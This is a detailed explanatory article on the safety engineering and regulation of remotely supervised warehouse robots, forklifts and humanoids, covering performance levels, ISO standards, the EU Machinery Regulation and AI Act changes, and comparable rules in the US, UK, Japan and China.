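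This works only if neither the policy nor the operator can change the limits. Engineers can password-protect the settings and record their checksum. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes comparing checksums as a quick way to see whether the settings have changed since the last inspection. A company that installs a new policy every week could run the same check each time.

### What the safety layer limits

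One common method is speed and separation monitoring. Sensors track how close people are, and the robot slows when someone enters an outer zone and stops when they enter an inner one. The robot has to start stopping while the person is still at least this far away:

S = v_person × (t_react + t_stop) + v_robot × t_react + d_brake + margin

The first term is how far the person walks before the robot stops. The next two are how far the robot moves before and during braking, and the margin covers measurement errors and the person's outstretched arm. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot arm moving at 1.5 m/s, which reacts in 0.1 s and brakes in 0.4 s. With a margin of 0.2 m, the distance is 0.80 + 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 1.45 m. If the robot arm slows to 0.25 m/s and can then brake in 0.1 s, the distance falls to 0.56 m.

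Force limiting permits contact but keeps it too weak to injure. The arm may be light and slow by design, or sensors in its joints may detect a collision and stop the arm. Some parts of the body, such as the face and throat, are too sensitive even for weak contact, so the design has to prevent any contact with them. OSHA notes that many installations combine force limiting with monitoring of the distance between robot and person. The robot works fast while nobody is near, then slows when someone approaches to a speed at which contact would be harmless.

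A safety layer can limit only what it measures, so an arm within its speed limit can still drop a box on someone's foot if the policy opens the gripper at the wrong moment. Engineers can reduce the risk from dropped loads without requiring the safety controller to assess each grasp. They can restrict the area in which the arm may carry loads, or choose a gripper that keeps its hold when the power fails.

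### Performance levels

ISO 13849-1, an international standard for safety-related controls, grades safety functions by performance level (PL), from PL a to PL e. Each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to protect people, as when a scanner keeps signalling a clear path while someone is in it, so a fault that only stops the machine does not count.

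| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Hours per failure at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| PL a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 |
| PL b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 |
| PL c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 333,000 |
| PL d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million |
| PL e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million |

Designers set the level a safety function must meet according to how badly someone could be hurt, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could get out of the way. They then calculate the function's failure rate from its parts and how those parts check one another.

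Suppose a safety function has two channels, either of which can stop the machine, and each fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours. A test every 24 hours finds any failure. Independent failures then disable both channels between tests about (10⁻⁵)² × 24, or 2.4 × 10⁻⁹, times per hour, which is better than PL e requires. But if 2% of failures disable both channels at once, for example through overheating, these add 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about 80 times as much, and reduce the result to PL d.

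Robots previously had to meet performance level d (PL d) with a category 3 architecture, in which no single fault may disable the safety function. According to *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by the Austrian automation company KEBA, the 2025 revision no longer requires category 3 if the failure probability is low enough. That could allow single-channel designs.

A performance level is little evidence that a safety function suits the site. A scanner that works perfectly at ankle height can miss someone leaning into the truck's path from a raised platform. The accident rate can therefore be much higher than the equipment's failure rate.

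### Why designers do not count on the operator or the policy

Machine designers must address hazards in a fixed order. DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes three steps: remove the hazard by design, guard against what is left, and use warnings and instructions only for what the first two steps cannot eliminate. OSHA places supervision in the last group, alongside safe working procedures and permits. An attentive operator can add to the protection a scanner provides, but the designer may not leave out the scanner because an operator is watching.

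Estimated human error rates are too high for a safety function to depend on the remote operator. HEART, a British method from 1986 for estimating human error, gives a nominal error probability of 2% for a routine, well-practised task done quickly. For a completely familiar task done by a highly trained and motivated person with time to correct mistakes, it gives 0.04%. Suppose people step into a forklift's path ten times an hour and a remote operator has to stop it each time. On average, the operator would miss someone every five hours at 2%, or every 250 hours at 0.04%. To meet the PL d limit of one miss per million hours, the operator could miss only one person in ten million.

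The comparison is rough. HEART estimates errors per task, while a performance level measures equipment failures, and a failed scanner may miss everybody until someone notices. Most of the operator's misses would also be harmless because the pedestrian would jump aside. But the two rates differ by a factor of several thousand, so a large gap would remain after such corrections. The 2% figure is also low for an operator who supervises 15 trucks and may be looking at another one.

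A remote stop button can be part of a safety function, since engineers can rate the button, the link and the brakes. The rating covers what happens after someone presses the button, but not the decision to press it.

Designers cannot calculate a learned policy's failure rate from component data, because its errors do not come from parts wearing out. Testing would take too long, since by the 3/n rule 100 robots working 16 hours a day would need just over five years without a dangerous failure to show that the rate is within the limit for PL d. Adding a second copy of the policy as a redundant channel would not help either, because both copies would make the same mistake on the same image.

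### The standards for robots and trucks

ISO 10218 covers industrial arms, and a new edition came out in February 2025. Part 1 deals with the robot and Part 2 with the finished installation. The new Part 1 requires more than twenty safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition, according to *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit* by the Danish robot maker Universal Robots. Part 1 also separates light, slow, weak robots (Class I) from all others (Class II), which face stricter requirements.

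IDEC's *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026) lists a new section in Part 2 on local control, remote control and "single-point-of-control". Single-point-of-control means that only one control station can start the robot at a time. Other sections of the final draft (ISO, 2024) cover unexpected restarts and the instructions integrators must supply for remote interventions.

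An early draft, ISO (2021), excluded teleoperated manipulators, but the published scope in ISO (2025) does not. Remote operation alone therefore does not exempt a factory arm from the standard. Part 2 still excludes forklifts and installations open to the public, and it does not cover the hazards of an arm moving on a mobile base.

The American National Standards Institute's summary, *ISO 10218-1:2025*, describes a mode selector that staff can lock in each position, with one control or operating mode per position. Access codes can replace the key. The summary names manual, automatic and remote modes. "Remote" here traditionally means that external equipment, which may be a cabinet two metres away, starts the robot's program.

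ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks but excludes remotely controlled ones, according to ANSI's *ISO 3691-4:2023*. The reason is clearest in an older European standard, which defined a driverless truck as one whose safe operation does not depend on an operator (iTeh Standards, *Safety of industrial trucks*). ISO 3691-4 requires the brakes to engage automatically if the truck loses power or control of its speed or steering, and to stop it within the range at which it detects people. It also sets performance levels for detecting people, changing modes and braking, according to the German safety-equipment maker Pilz (2023).

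Third Wave's forklifts drive themselves but can also be driven remotely, so they fit this division badly. ISO 3691-4 allows driverless trucks to have additional manual modes. It is debatable whether steering from another building is such a mode or turns the machine into a remotely controlled truck, so a manufacturer would be wise to assess it separately. The easiest solution is to keep the person-detecting scanner active in every mode that has no operator on or beside the truck.

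| Standard | Machines | Status in late 2026 | Bearing on remote operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 | Industrial robots | Third edition, February 2025 | Lockable modes, one control station at a time, restart interlock |
| ISO 10218-2 | Complete robot installations | Second edition, February 2025 | Local and remote control, unexpected restart, remote interventions |
| ANSI/A3 R15.06 | Both of the above, in the US | Published October 2025, replacing the 2012 edition | Aligned with ISO 10218 |
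| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless trucks | Second edition, June 2023 | Excludes remotely controlled trucks, has sections on automatic restart and on three modes |
| ANSI/A3 R15.08 | Industrial mobile robots, in the US | Part 1 of 2020, reaffirmed in 2026; Part 2 of 2023; Part 3 of 2026 | Assigns duties to manufacturer, integrator and user |
| ISO 25785-1 | Robots that balance | Committee draft | Excludes robots whose travel only a person controls |

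In Europe, the standards body CEN adopted Part 1 of ISO (2025) without changes, and national bodies have until March 2027 to withdraw conflicting standards. In the US, ANSI reports that R15.06 grew from 162 to 374 pages, a rough indication of how much integrators have to relearn. OSHA's manual still refers to the 2012 edition.

Part 1 of R15.08 is the oldest text in the table because, as ANSI notes, the 2026 reaffirmation made no technical changes. The newer parts cover fleets and the duties of the company that uses the robots. The series mainly assumes that people around the robots have been trained, so it suits warehouses better than pavements. An international counterpart from ISO is still a working draft and covers industrial mobile robots other than trucks and balancing machines.

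### Restarting a robot from a distance

Suppose a worker walks through a light curtain into a robot cell, and the arm makes a protective stop. The worker picks up a fallen parcel and goes behind a conveyor to look for another. An operator 3,000 km away sees a stopped robot, a signal that the light curtain is clear and a "resume" button, while the worker is still in the cell.

A clear signal from a light-beam sensor means only that nothing is blocking the beam. OSHA describes an accident in which a service worker cleaned such a sensor's reflector while the robot was in automatic mode. Cleaning the reflector restored the signal, so the robot resumed its program and its arm struck the worker.

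When a robot has stopped because someone entered its space, the way it restarts depends on sensor coverage. If sensors cover the whole space the robot can reach, it can resume by itself once they show that everyone has left. OSHA describes this arrangement as a monitored stop: the motors keep their power, the safety controller checks that nothing moves, and sensors continue to monitor for people. If people can stand somewhere the sensors don't cover, a restart interlock keeps the robot still until someone resets it. ISO 13849-1 requires the reset control to be outside the danger zone, in a position with a good view of it. Resetting must not start the robot, which needs a separate command.

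A remote operator is outside the danger zone but has a limited view of it. Cameras don't show what is behind a rack or under a conveyor, and a dirty lens or frozen picture can make an occupied cell look empty. Checking four views for five seconds each takes 20 seconds, long enough for someone walking at 1.5 m/s to cover 30 m and enter the area that the operator checked first. The operator also can't tell from the cameras that a colleague is about to go back in for a forgotten tool, whereas on-site staff can shout and wait for an answer.

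A company can close part of this gap with more cameras, a time stamp on each picture, and a siren and a few seconds' delay before the robot moves. Safety-rated sensors inside the cell do more, because they keep monitoring it after the operator has sent the command. The site's risk assessment determines whether these measures are sufficient. ISO 13850 is more explicit about emergency stops and requires someone to release the stop device by hand where it was pressed, so a remote operator cannot do it.

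Applied to common stops, these rules suggest the following division of work.

| Why the machine stopped | What someone has to establish | Who or what can do it |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian crossed a truck's path | The path is clear | The truck's scanner, if it covers the whole path |
| The network connection failed | The link is back and the path is clear | The operator and the scanner together |
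| Someone walked into a robot cell | Nobody is still inside | On-site staff, or safety-rated sensors that cover the whole cell |
| Someone opened a gate to clear a jam | Everyone who went in has come out | The people who went in |
| Someone pressed an emergency stop | The danger has passed | On-site staff, at the button |

The first two rows probably cover most stops of mobile robots, so a remote operator can handle much of the work. A remote operator can do less for robot cells, so a company that wants to run them at night with nobody on site may have to leave some of them stopped until morning.

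### Keeping remote control out during maintenance

According to DGUV, setting up a robot unavoidably requires some work inside the protected space, so robots have separate modes for it. In manual mode, a technician holds a portable control panel, and the robot moves at no more than 250 mm per second. At that speed it covers 12.5 cm in half a second, which gives the technician a chance to step back. The panel normally has an enabling switch that the technician must hold in a middle position. Letting go or squeezing hard in fright stops the robot.

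A remote command at this point could kill the technician, even if the same command would have been harmless a minute earlier. Single-point-of-control prevents this by making the robot reject start commands from any other source, including an operator with a valid password, once the technician has taken local control. The third edition of Part 1 (ISO, 2025) includes single-point-of-control among the safety functions, alongside the restart interlock. A remote operator can still be allowed to stop the robot, since that endangers nobody.

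When a repair doesn't require the robot to move, the technician switches off the power and locks the switch in the off position with a personal padlock, a procedure known in US rules as lockout. OSHA describes a case in which a colleague accidentally tripped the power switch while a maintenance worker was servicing a robot, and the robot's arm hit the worker's hand. A remote operator could make the same mistake without seeing the worker. A "maintenance" label in the fleet software cannot replace the lock, because someone at another desk can clear it.

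When the work is done, everyone leaves the cell and removes their own lock. Someone then closes the gate, resets the cell from outside and returns the selector to automatic or remote. The remote operator's resume button should have no effect until these steps are complete, so that only a deliberate action on site can return control to the operator.

### Robots that fall when they stop

Cutting the power makes most machines safer. Brakes clamp a robot arm's joints, and a truck comes to rest on its wheels. But a two-legged robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints, so it may collapse if it loses power.

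If a humanoid 1.7 m tall and weighing 70 kg fell like a rigid pole, starting five degrees off vertical, it would hit the floor after about 1.2 seconds with its head moving at roughly 7 m/s. With its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor, the fall would release about 600 joules, as much as a 10 kg box dropped from six metres. A real robot would buckle at the knees and probably land less hard, but a person beside it would have little time to move.

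Alternatively, the robot can stop walking but keep its power on and its balance control running. This weakens the layered design, because protection then depends on complicated software that has to work after the stop. If the learned policy also keeps the robot upright, the safety controller cannot just disconnect it. The robot then needs a separate balance controller that can take over mid-step, and engineers have to show how reliable that controller is.

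A legged humanoid could kneel or sit before switching off. If this takes three seconds, someone approaching at 1.6 m/s walks 4.8 m before it finishes. Adding the robot's height of 1.7 m, in case it topples halfway down, gives 6.5 m of clear floor in every direction, which most warehouse aisles don't have. A humanoid upper body on a wide, wheeled base that stays upright without power avoids the problem, but it can't climb stairs.

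The existing standards do not deal with falling. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, the truck standard excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of moving about, and the standard for service robots does not apply to industrial sites. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, was a working draft in June 2025 (ISO, 2025). By June 2026, ISO had started consultation on a committee draft. Later drafts normally go to ballot before publication.

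*How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by Novanta, a component maker that takes part in the drafting, gives a three-year schedule from July 2025, which would end in mid-2028. The drafting group wants to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers decide how to achieve them. The draft covers legged and wheeled balancing robots in workplaces closed to the public. It excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel only a person controls, so a humanoid that someone steers all the time would not be covered, even though it can fall over just as easily. A second part, on complete installations, is to follow.

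For now, distance and barriers are the main protection for people near humanoid robots. In 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that Agility Robotics' two-legged robot Digit moved boxes in a warehouse area closed off by panels or laser barriers. GXO and Apptronik want Apollo to work alongside staff, and their trials are meant to validate the safety requirements first, according to Robotics & Automation News. If deployment starts in late 2027 as planned, the first robots will probably be at work before ISO 25785-1 is published.

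### Does strict separation waste the operator's judgement?

A scanner stops a truck because a strip of plastic wrap is hanging from a pallet. The operator can see that it is plastic but cannot override the safety controller to let the truck continue. Critics of strict separation can reasonably object that the system gives the operator, who understands the scene, less authority than a scanner that only measures distances.

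But permission to override would apply to every stop. Suppose a truck stops twice an hour, one stop in 500 involves a person still in the way, and the operator overlooks that person 2% of the time. The operator then wrongly overrides the scanner at a rate of 2 × 0.002 × 0.02, or 8 × 10⁻⁵ per truck-hour. This is once in 12,500 hours for each truck, or once in 833 hours for a fleet of 15. The per-truck rate, if it were an equipment failure rate, would fall in the range of PL a, the weakest level. Operators who have seen hundreds of stops caused by strips of plastic may well overlook a person more than 2% of the time.

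The designer can still use the operator's judgement by always letting the operator reduce the truck's movement but never override the safety function. For instance, the operator can stop a truck because a stack of boxes is leaning, which the scanner might not detect. To get past the plastic, the operator can choose another route or switch to a slow mode with a shorter scanner range. With the braking and sensor delay from the stopping-distance example, a truck at 0.3 m/s stops within 6 cm instead of 1.53 m, so the scanner can safely let it come much closer to objects while still stopping it for anything directly in front.

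Some stops have no such solution, for example when the plastic is stuck to the scanner itself and on-site staff have to remove it. This costs money, and staff who deal with needless stops every day may be tempted to disable the scanner. A company with that problem would do better to fix the loose wrap or buy a scanner that can handle it than to give the operator an override button.

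## What the law allows a remote supervisor to do

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will impose a similar limit on mobile machines from 20 January 2027. A person supervising an autonomous forklift from a distance may only stop it, start it or move it somewhere safe, and the forklift must perform its safety functions by itself whatever that person orders. The regulation replaces a 2006 directive that, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)202* (2021), allowed for a driver who rides on the machine, walks with it or guides it by remote control, but not for a machine with no driver.

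The regulation covers the design and sale of machines, while member states make most of the rules on how employers use them. Machines that manufacturers placed on the market before 20 January 2027 can stay on sale under the old directive, so a forklift supplied in December 2026 does not need the new supervisory features.

### Supervisors and drivers

Annex III of the regulation contains the safety requirements and defines two roles that the same person might fill at the same desk. A driver is responsible for a machine's movement and may guide it by remote control. A supervisor is responsible for the supervision of autonomous mobile machinery, which has a mode in which it ensures all its essential safety functions without permanent interaction from an operator. (In the regulation, "operator" also includes technicians who install, clean or repair a machine.)

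The supervisor works through the supervisory function. Section 3.2.4 sets four conditions for it:

- The supervisor can only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state.
- These actions are available only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and while its protective devices are working.
- The supervisor receives a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, and an alert when an unforeseen or dangerous situation requires action.
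- The machine cannot operate while the supervisory function is inactive.

Suppose an autonomous forklift stops across a fire exit with a pallet raised two metres. The supervisor may move it into an empty bay and have it lower the pallet. Section 3.3 requires the forklift to keep performing its safety functions during that move, so it would still have to brake for someone who steps behind it. The supervisor may not then put the pallet on its shelf, because the supervisor may only stop the forklift, start it or move it to safety.

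The regulation sets no maximum number of machines per supervisor. Its definition of the supervisory function mentions "non permanent" surveillance, so one person may look after many machines and respond to alerts. But starting a machine requires a view of it, so a button that restarts 15 forklifts at once is hard to justify.

### What the wording leaves open

The second condition covers every action in the list, including stopping. Read literally, it forbids a supervisor to stop the forklift if the camera has failed or the supervisor learns that the scanner is broken, though nobody can have intended that. A manufacturer can avoid the problem by making the forklift stop by itself as soon as the camera or scanner fails.

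It is also unclear how much the supervisor has to see. A forklift's working area may be an entire warehouse, and few warehouses have cameras covering every aisle. The sensible interpretation is that the supervisor must see the space the machine could reach during the ordered movement. Section 3.6.3.3 requires the instructions to describe the machine's travel and working areas, so a manufacturer could make the duty easier to meet by dividing a large site into small areas.

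The requirement that the function be "active" could mean only that the equipment is switched on and connected, or it could also require someone to be at the desk. Since alerts are supposed to reach a supervisor, leaving the office empty all night probably doesn't comply, though it might if the supervisor carries a tablet. On either interpretation, a lost connection seems to make the function inactive. A three-minute network failure would then stop a fleet of 15 forklifts, losing 45 forklift-minutes of work, even if every forklift could have continued safely.

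Remote assistance does not fit the list of permitted actions well. An operator who tells a forklift to take another aisle, or points to the pallet it should lift, is not stopping it, starting it or moving it to safety. A manufacturer could argue that these instructions are ordinary work orders, like those a fleet manager sends, and do not pass through the supervisory function. This is plausible as long as the forklift drives itself and its safety functions stay on, but the regulation does not settle the question.

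### When a supervisor becomes a driver

An operator who steers the forklift to finish its task guides the machine and is responsible for its movement, which matches the definition of a driver. Completing a mobile robot's task by teleoperation therefore appears to be remote driving, a separate mode with its own requirements. No court or authority has confirmed this reading of the text.

| | Supervisor | Remote driver |
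|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Stop, start, move to safety | Drive and operate the machine |
| Required view | Movement and working area, directly or indirectly | Enough to operate without endangering anyone |
| Attention | Not permanent | Continuous in practice |
| Lost connection | The machine cannot operate once the function is inactive | The machine stops automatically and immediately |
| Protection of people nearby | A fence, or sensors on the machine that detect people | A warning of the machine's movements, or devices that protect against impact |

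Section 3.3.3 requires a remote-controlled machine to stop if the driver loses control, if it receives a stop signal, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if no validation signal (in effect a heartbeat) arrives within a specified time, which the manufacturer chooses. The machine may respond only to its intended control units, and each unit must clearly show which machine it controls. If its operating modes need different protective measures, the machine needs a lockable mode selector or an equivalent, such as a login that lets some staff only supervise and others also drive.

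The two roles can overlap. A pallet halfway into a rack is unsafe, and the safest thing to do may be to push it all the way in, which also finishes the job. An operator who does this occasionally could reasonably call it a move to safety. If operators finish 40 pallets a day this way, the company is using the machine for remote driving, and the manufacturer should have designed it for that.

It is also debatable whether a forklift's person-detecting scanner may be off while someone drives the forklift remotely. Under the provisions on remote-controlled machines, a siren or a flashing light could replace it. However, the regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as machinery that has an autonomous mode, whether or not that mode is in use, and such machinery must have a fenced zone, sensors that detect people, or both. On that reading, the scanner stays on in every mode, which is also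 the easiest way to deal with the gap in ISO 3691-4.

Third Wave's forklifts have four modes and would need assessment under nearly all of these provisions. The operator is a supervisor in the fully autonomous mode and a driver in remote operation. In remote assist, the operator could be either, depending on whether they answer a question or steer.

The Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation that may resolve some of this, and a working group is dealing with autonomous mobile machines. *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a web page by the machine-safety software firm IBF Solutions, reported in November 2026 that the notes on these machines were still being finalised. The Commission's full guide was due by the end of the year, but it will not bind national courts or authorities.

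### Fixed arms have fewer rules

The driver and supervisor provisions are in chapter 3 of Annex III, which covers the risks of mobility. A picking arm bolted to the floor falls under the general requirements in chapter 1 instead. These contain no list of permitted remote actions, so an operator may click on a parcel, steer the gripper or finish the whole task by teleoperation. A mobile arm or a walking humanoid must also meet chapter 3 because it moves between workplaces.

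The general rules still restrict remote restarts. From each control position, the person starting the machine must be able to make sure that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning, such as a siren, and people must have time to leave or prevent the start. If a machine has several control positions, using one must block the others, except for stop controls. Losing or regaining the network connection must not cause a hazard, such as an unexpected start or a dropped load.

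### Concentration, tampering and changing software

Section 1.1.6 directs manufacturers to reduce fatigue and stress, including by avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration (point (e)). This is a principle to take into account and does not limit shift length. A system that relies on someone watching 20 camera feeds for a rare fault would be hard to reconcile with it, while one that alerts the supervisor fits well. The same list tells manufacturers to avoid a work rate determined by the machine. That could matter for an operator who answers 80 calls an hour because 15 robots stop that often, although the regulation was probably aimed at people feeding presses and conveyors.

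Section 1.1.9 covers tampering. Connecting a remote device must not lead to a hazardous situation, and manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption. The machine must be able to show which software it needs to operate safely, and must collect evidence of legitimate and illegitimate interventions in its software. Section 1.2.1 adds that the controls must withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks. IBF Solutions reports that the Machinery Expert Group (2025), in which the Commission meets national authorities, approved the guide's chapter on these provisions in November 2026, as one of the first four chapters it approved.

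"Intervention" in these sections means a change to hardware or software, so an operator who frees a stuck robot or clicks on a parcel is not intervening. One data-retention rule requires a log for five years after each upload of safety software. The other applies to machines with self-evolving behaviour and requires data on the decisions of software-based safety systems to be kept for a year. Both records serve only to show authorities that the machine complies, and a company could keep them without knowing how often its operators help the robots.

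The rules on self-evolving behaviour affect robots that learn from operators' corrections. Before selling such a robot, the manufacturer must assess the foreseeable hazards of its planned evolution. The controls must keep the robot within its defined task and movement space. Neither the robot nor its users may change settings or rules in a way that could cause a hazard, even while the robot is learning. Weekly retraining is possible under these rules if the manufacturer planned for it and a separate safety layer sets the limits.

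A customer who retrains the robot in a way the manufacturer did not plan may take on a manufacturer's legal duties. This happens if the change creates a hazard that calls for a new protective device, and that device requires changes to the safety controls. The law calls such a change a substantial modification. A new policy that only changes how the robot grips boxes is unlikely to meet this test, but adding remote driving to an old forklift might.

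The strictest procedure in Annex I, assessment by an independent body, applies to self-evolving machine-learning systems that provide a safety function. Makers of ordinary person-detecting devices can assess their own products if they follow the relevant harmonised standards. It is disputed whether a neural network that stops learning before sale counts as self-evolving. Annex I does not list the learned policy that steers the robot, so a manufacturer who leaves safety to a conventional scanner avoids the independent assessment. The Machinery Expert Group noted that member states had to send the Commission accident data by July 2025 for revising the Annex I lists. The next data are due five years later, so accidents with remotely supervised robots may take a long time to change the lists.

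### Regulation 2026/1744 and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on high-risk AI systems. Both the Act and the Machinery Regulation were going to apply directly to AI that performs safety functions in machines. Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this on 27 July 2026 by moving machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The AI Act still determines which systems are high-risk, but the duties will come through machinery law. The Commission must add them to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which should apply by 2 August 2028.

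AI in machinery is high-risk only if it meets two conditions, according to a UK government memorandum in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026). The AI must be a safety component, meaning that its purpose is to reduce a risk to people or property, or that its failure could endanger them. The product must also belong to a category that requires independent assessment, even if makers in that category can avoid the assessment by following harmonised standards. The UK government expects relatively few machines to qualify at present. Software that only makes picking faster does not qualify, and a forklift's learned driving policy probably doesn't either if a conventional scanner protects people.

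Employing a remote supervisor does not change a system's classification, because human oversight is one of the duties that high-risk systems have to meet, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a legal summary of draft Commission guidelines from May 2026. A manufacturer also cannot avoid the high-risk classification by assessing its own product, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*.

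The duties set to move into machinery law include risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logs, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. Human oversight will be the hardest to adapt. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system and, where appropriate, override its output. If that system detects pedestrians, overriding it would conflict with section 3.3 of the Machinery Regulation. The delegated acts could resolve this conflict by allowing only overrides that slow or stop the machine.

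Supporters of the change wanted to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, explains that manufacturers should no longer need separate assessments of the AI component under the AI Act and of the complete machine. Bracy's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* reports that Germany pushed hard for lighter rules for industry and that the trade association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the exemption. It also quotes the consumer organisation BEUC, which objected that the wider reform creates dangerous loopholes. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation, notes that the machinery amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

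Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues against it. It gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The article argues that no AI-specific duties will apply to machinery for two years, and that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

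The objection is partly right. Manufacturers may follow the AI Act's standards in the meantime to show that they comply with machinery law, but they don't have to. The Machinery Regulation has nothing as detailed as the AI Act's rules on training data. The regulation's one-year record of safety decisions would help in the forklift example if the system were self-evolving, but the record is for authorities, not for the driver or a safety representative.

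But most of the two-year gap would exist anyway. The same reform postponed the high-risk duties for AI in all products to 2 August 2028, so machinery would have had none before then even if it had stayed in Section A. The move to Section B increases the risk of delay after that date because, instead of applying automatically, the duties apply only if the Commission has written them. Their strength also depends on what it writes.

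### The United States regulates the employer

The United States has no general machinery law that manufacturers must satisfy before selling a robot, and no federal workplace standard specific to robots. OSHA relies on general rules that bind employers. About half the states run their own workplace safety programmes, which must be at least as effective as OSHA's.

The broadest rule is the general duty clause, section 5(a)(1) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are causing or likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To prove a violation, OSHA must show that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause serious harm, and that a feasible remedy was available. Voluntary standards such as R15.06 can help show that an industry recognises a hazard. A warehouse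 could therefore violate the clause by relying on a remote operator to notice pedestrians, even though no rule specifically forbids that arrangement.

The machine-guarding rule requires employers to protect people near a machine from its moving parts, whoever controls it. Under the lockout rule, push buttons and other control circuits do not count as energy-isolating devices, so a remote operator who pauses a machine has not locked it out.

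The forklift rule fits remote driving worst. Employers must ensure that each forklift operator is competent by providing formal instruction and practical training, then evaluating the operator's driving in the workplace, with a new evaluation at least every three years. The training must cover local conditions such as floors, narrow aisles and pedestrian traffic. A remote driver who serves ten warehouses would need to know the conditions at all ten, which reduces the benefit of sharing operators between sites. The rule has no separate category for a supervisor who restarts trucks but never steers them.

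The same rule treats a truck as unattended when its operator is at least 25 feet (7.6 m) away, even with the truck in view, or when the operator has left the truck and can't see it. An unattended truck must have its forks lowered, its power off and its brakes set. Taken literally, this would forbid driving a forklift from another building, because the driver is always too far away. The rule was written to stop operators from walking away from a running truck, and a remote driver who is watching the forks has arguably not left it unattended. But that argument relies on the rule's purpose rather than its wording, so a cautious company would ask OSHA for a written interpretation before operating this way.

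### Britain, Japan and China

The United Kingdom will have two sets of product rules from January 2027. Northern Ireland follows the EU Machinery Regulation under the Windsor Framework. Great Britain keeps its 2008 rules, which are based on the old directive and have no supervisor category, though the government intends to align them with the regulation, according to the Department for the Economy document. Great Britain also accepts machines that meet EU requirements, so a manufacturer can sell the same forklift in both markets.

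British workplace law already covers remote control. The Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998 require a remote-controlled vehicle that could endanger people to stop automatically when it leaves its control range. If it could crush or hit someone, it generally needs protection against that as well. The stopping rule dates from a time when remote control usually meant a handset with a limited radio range. A forklift on a mobile network has no obvious range, so the nearest equivalent is to stop when the connection fails. The regulations also require employers, as far as is reasonably practicable, to let the person at the controls make sure nobody is in danger before starting a machine.

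In Japan, the Ordinance on Industrial Safety and Health requires employers to use a fence or other protection where contact with an industrial robot could be dangerous. Since 2013 the labour ministry has accepted work without a fence if a risk assessment shows that the danger is gone. Employers must also train people who program or inspect a robot within its reach, and anyone who operates the equipment with them from outside that area. The training rule could cover a remote operator who helps a technician inside the cell, but probably not one who recovers a dropped can in an empty room. Forklift drivers also need formal training, which must be at a registered institution if the truck can lift a tonne or more.

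China's Work Safety Law requires employers to train their workers and manage hazards. China also classes forklifts as special equipment, which is subject to its own inspections, and requires their drivers to hold an official certificate. Like the American training rule, the certificate requirement is written for forklifts that have a driver. The general workplace rules in all three countries appear to have no equivalent of the EU's supervisor, who has a fixed list of permitted actions.

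### Vehicles that leave the yard

The Machinery Regulation excludes motor vehicles covered by EU vehicle-approval law, so it does not cover an ordinary lorry, even one that only moves trailers around a yard. A yard tractor that was never approved for the road usually counts as machinery. If a vehicle drives on a public road, traffic law applies as well.

Germany has allowed remotely driven vehicles on public roads since 1 December 2025, under a five-year trial ordinance. A qualified person, who is legally the driver, steers from a control station, and the vehicle may travel only in an approved operating area. A logistics company could use such vehicles on a short public road between a warehouse and a container terminal, but each vehicle still needs someone at the controls for the whole trip.

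A separate German law, passed in 2021, covers the supervision of autonomous vehicles on roads in approved areas. It provides for a technical supervisor who can switch the vehicle off and approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes, such as driving around an obstacle. The vehicle then carries out the manoeuvre itself. The law thus explicitly permits a form of remote assistance that the Machinery Regulation's list for forklifts does not include.

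### Operators in another country

If an operator in Manila drives a forklift in Rotterdam, the Machinery Regulation applies to the forklift because it is in the EU. It arguably also applies to the design of the control desk, because the desk is part of how the machine works. The manufacturer would have to give the operator an adequate view and a reliable stop control wherever the desk is. The regulation does not cover the operator's working hours.

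EU working-time law entitles workers to 11 hours of rest a day and generally limits night workers to an average of eight hours in 24. It does not normally cover someone who lives and works in the Philippines for a Philippine employer. The EU's rules on posted workers do not apply either, because they cover people sent to work in another country, and this operator stays in the Philippines. Philippine law governs the job instead. It sets a normal working day of eight hours and requires extra pay for overtime and at least 10% more for work between 10 pm and 6 am. If the operator is tired in the twelfth hour of a shift, the people at risk are in Rotterdam, but the local limits on working hours do not cover the operator.

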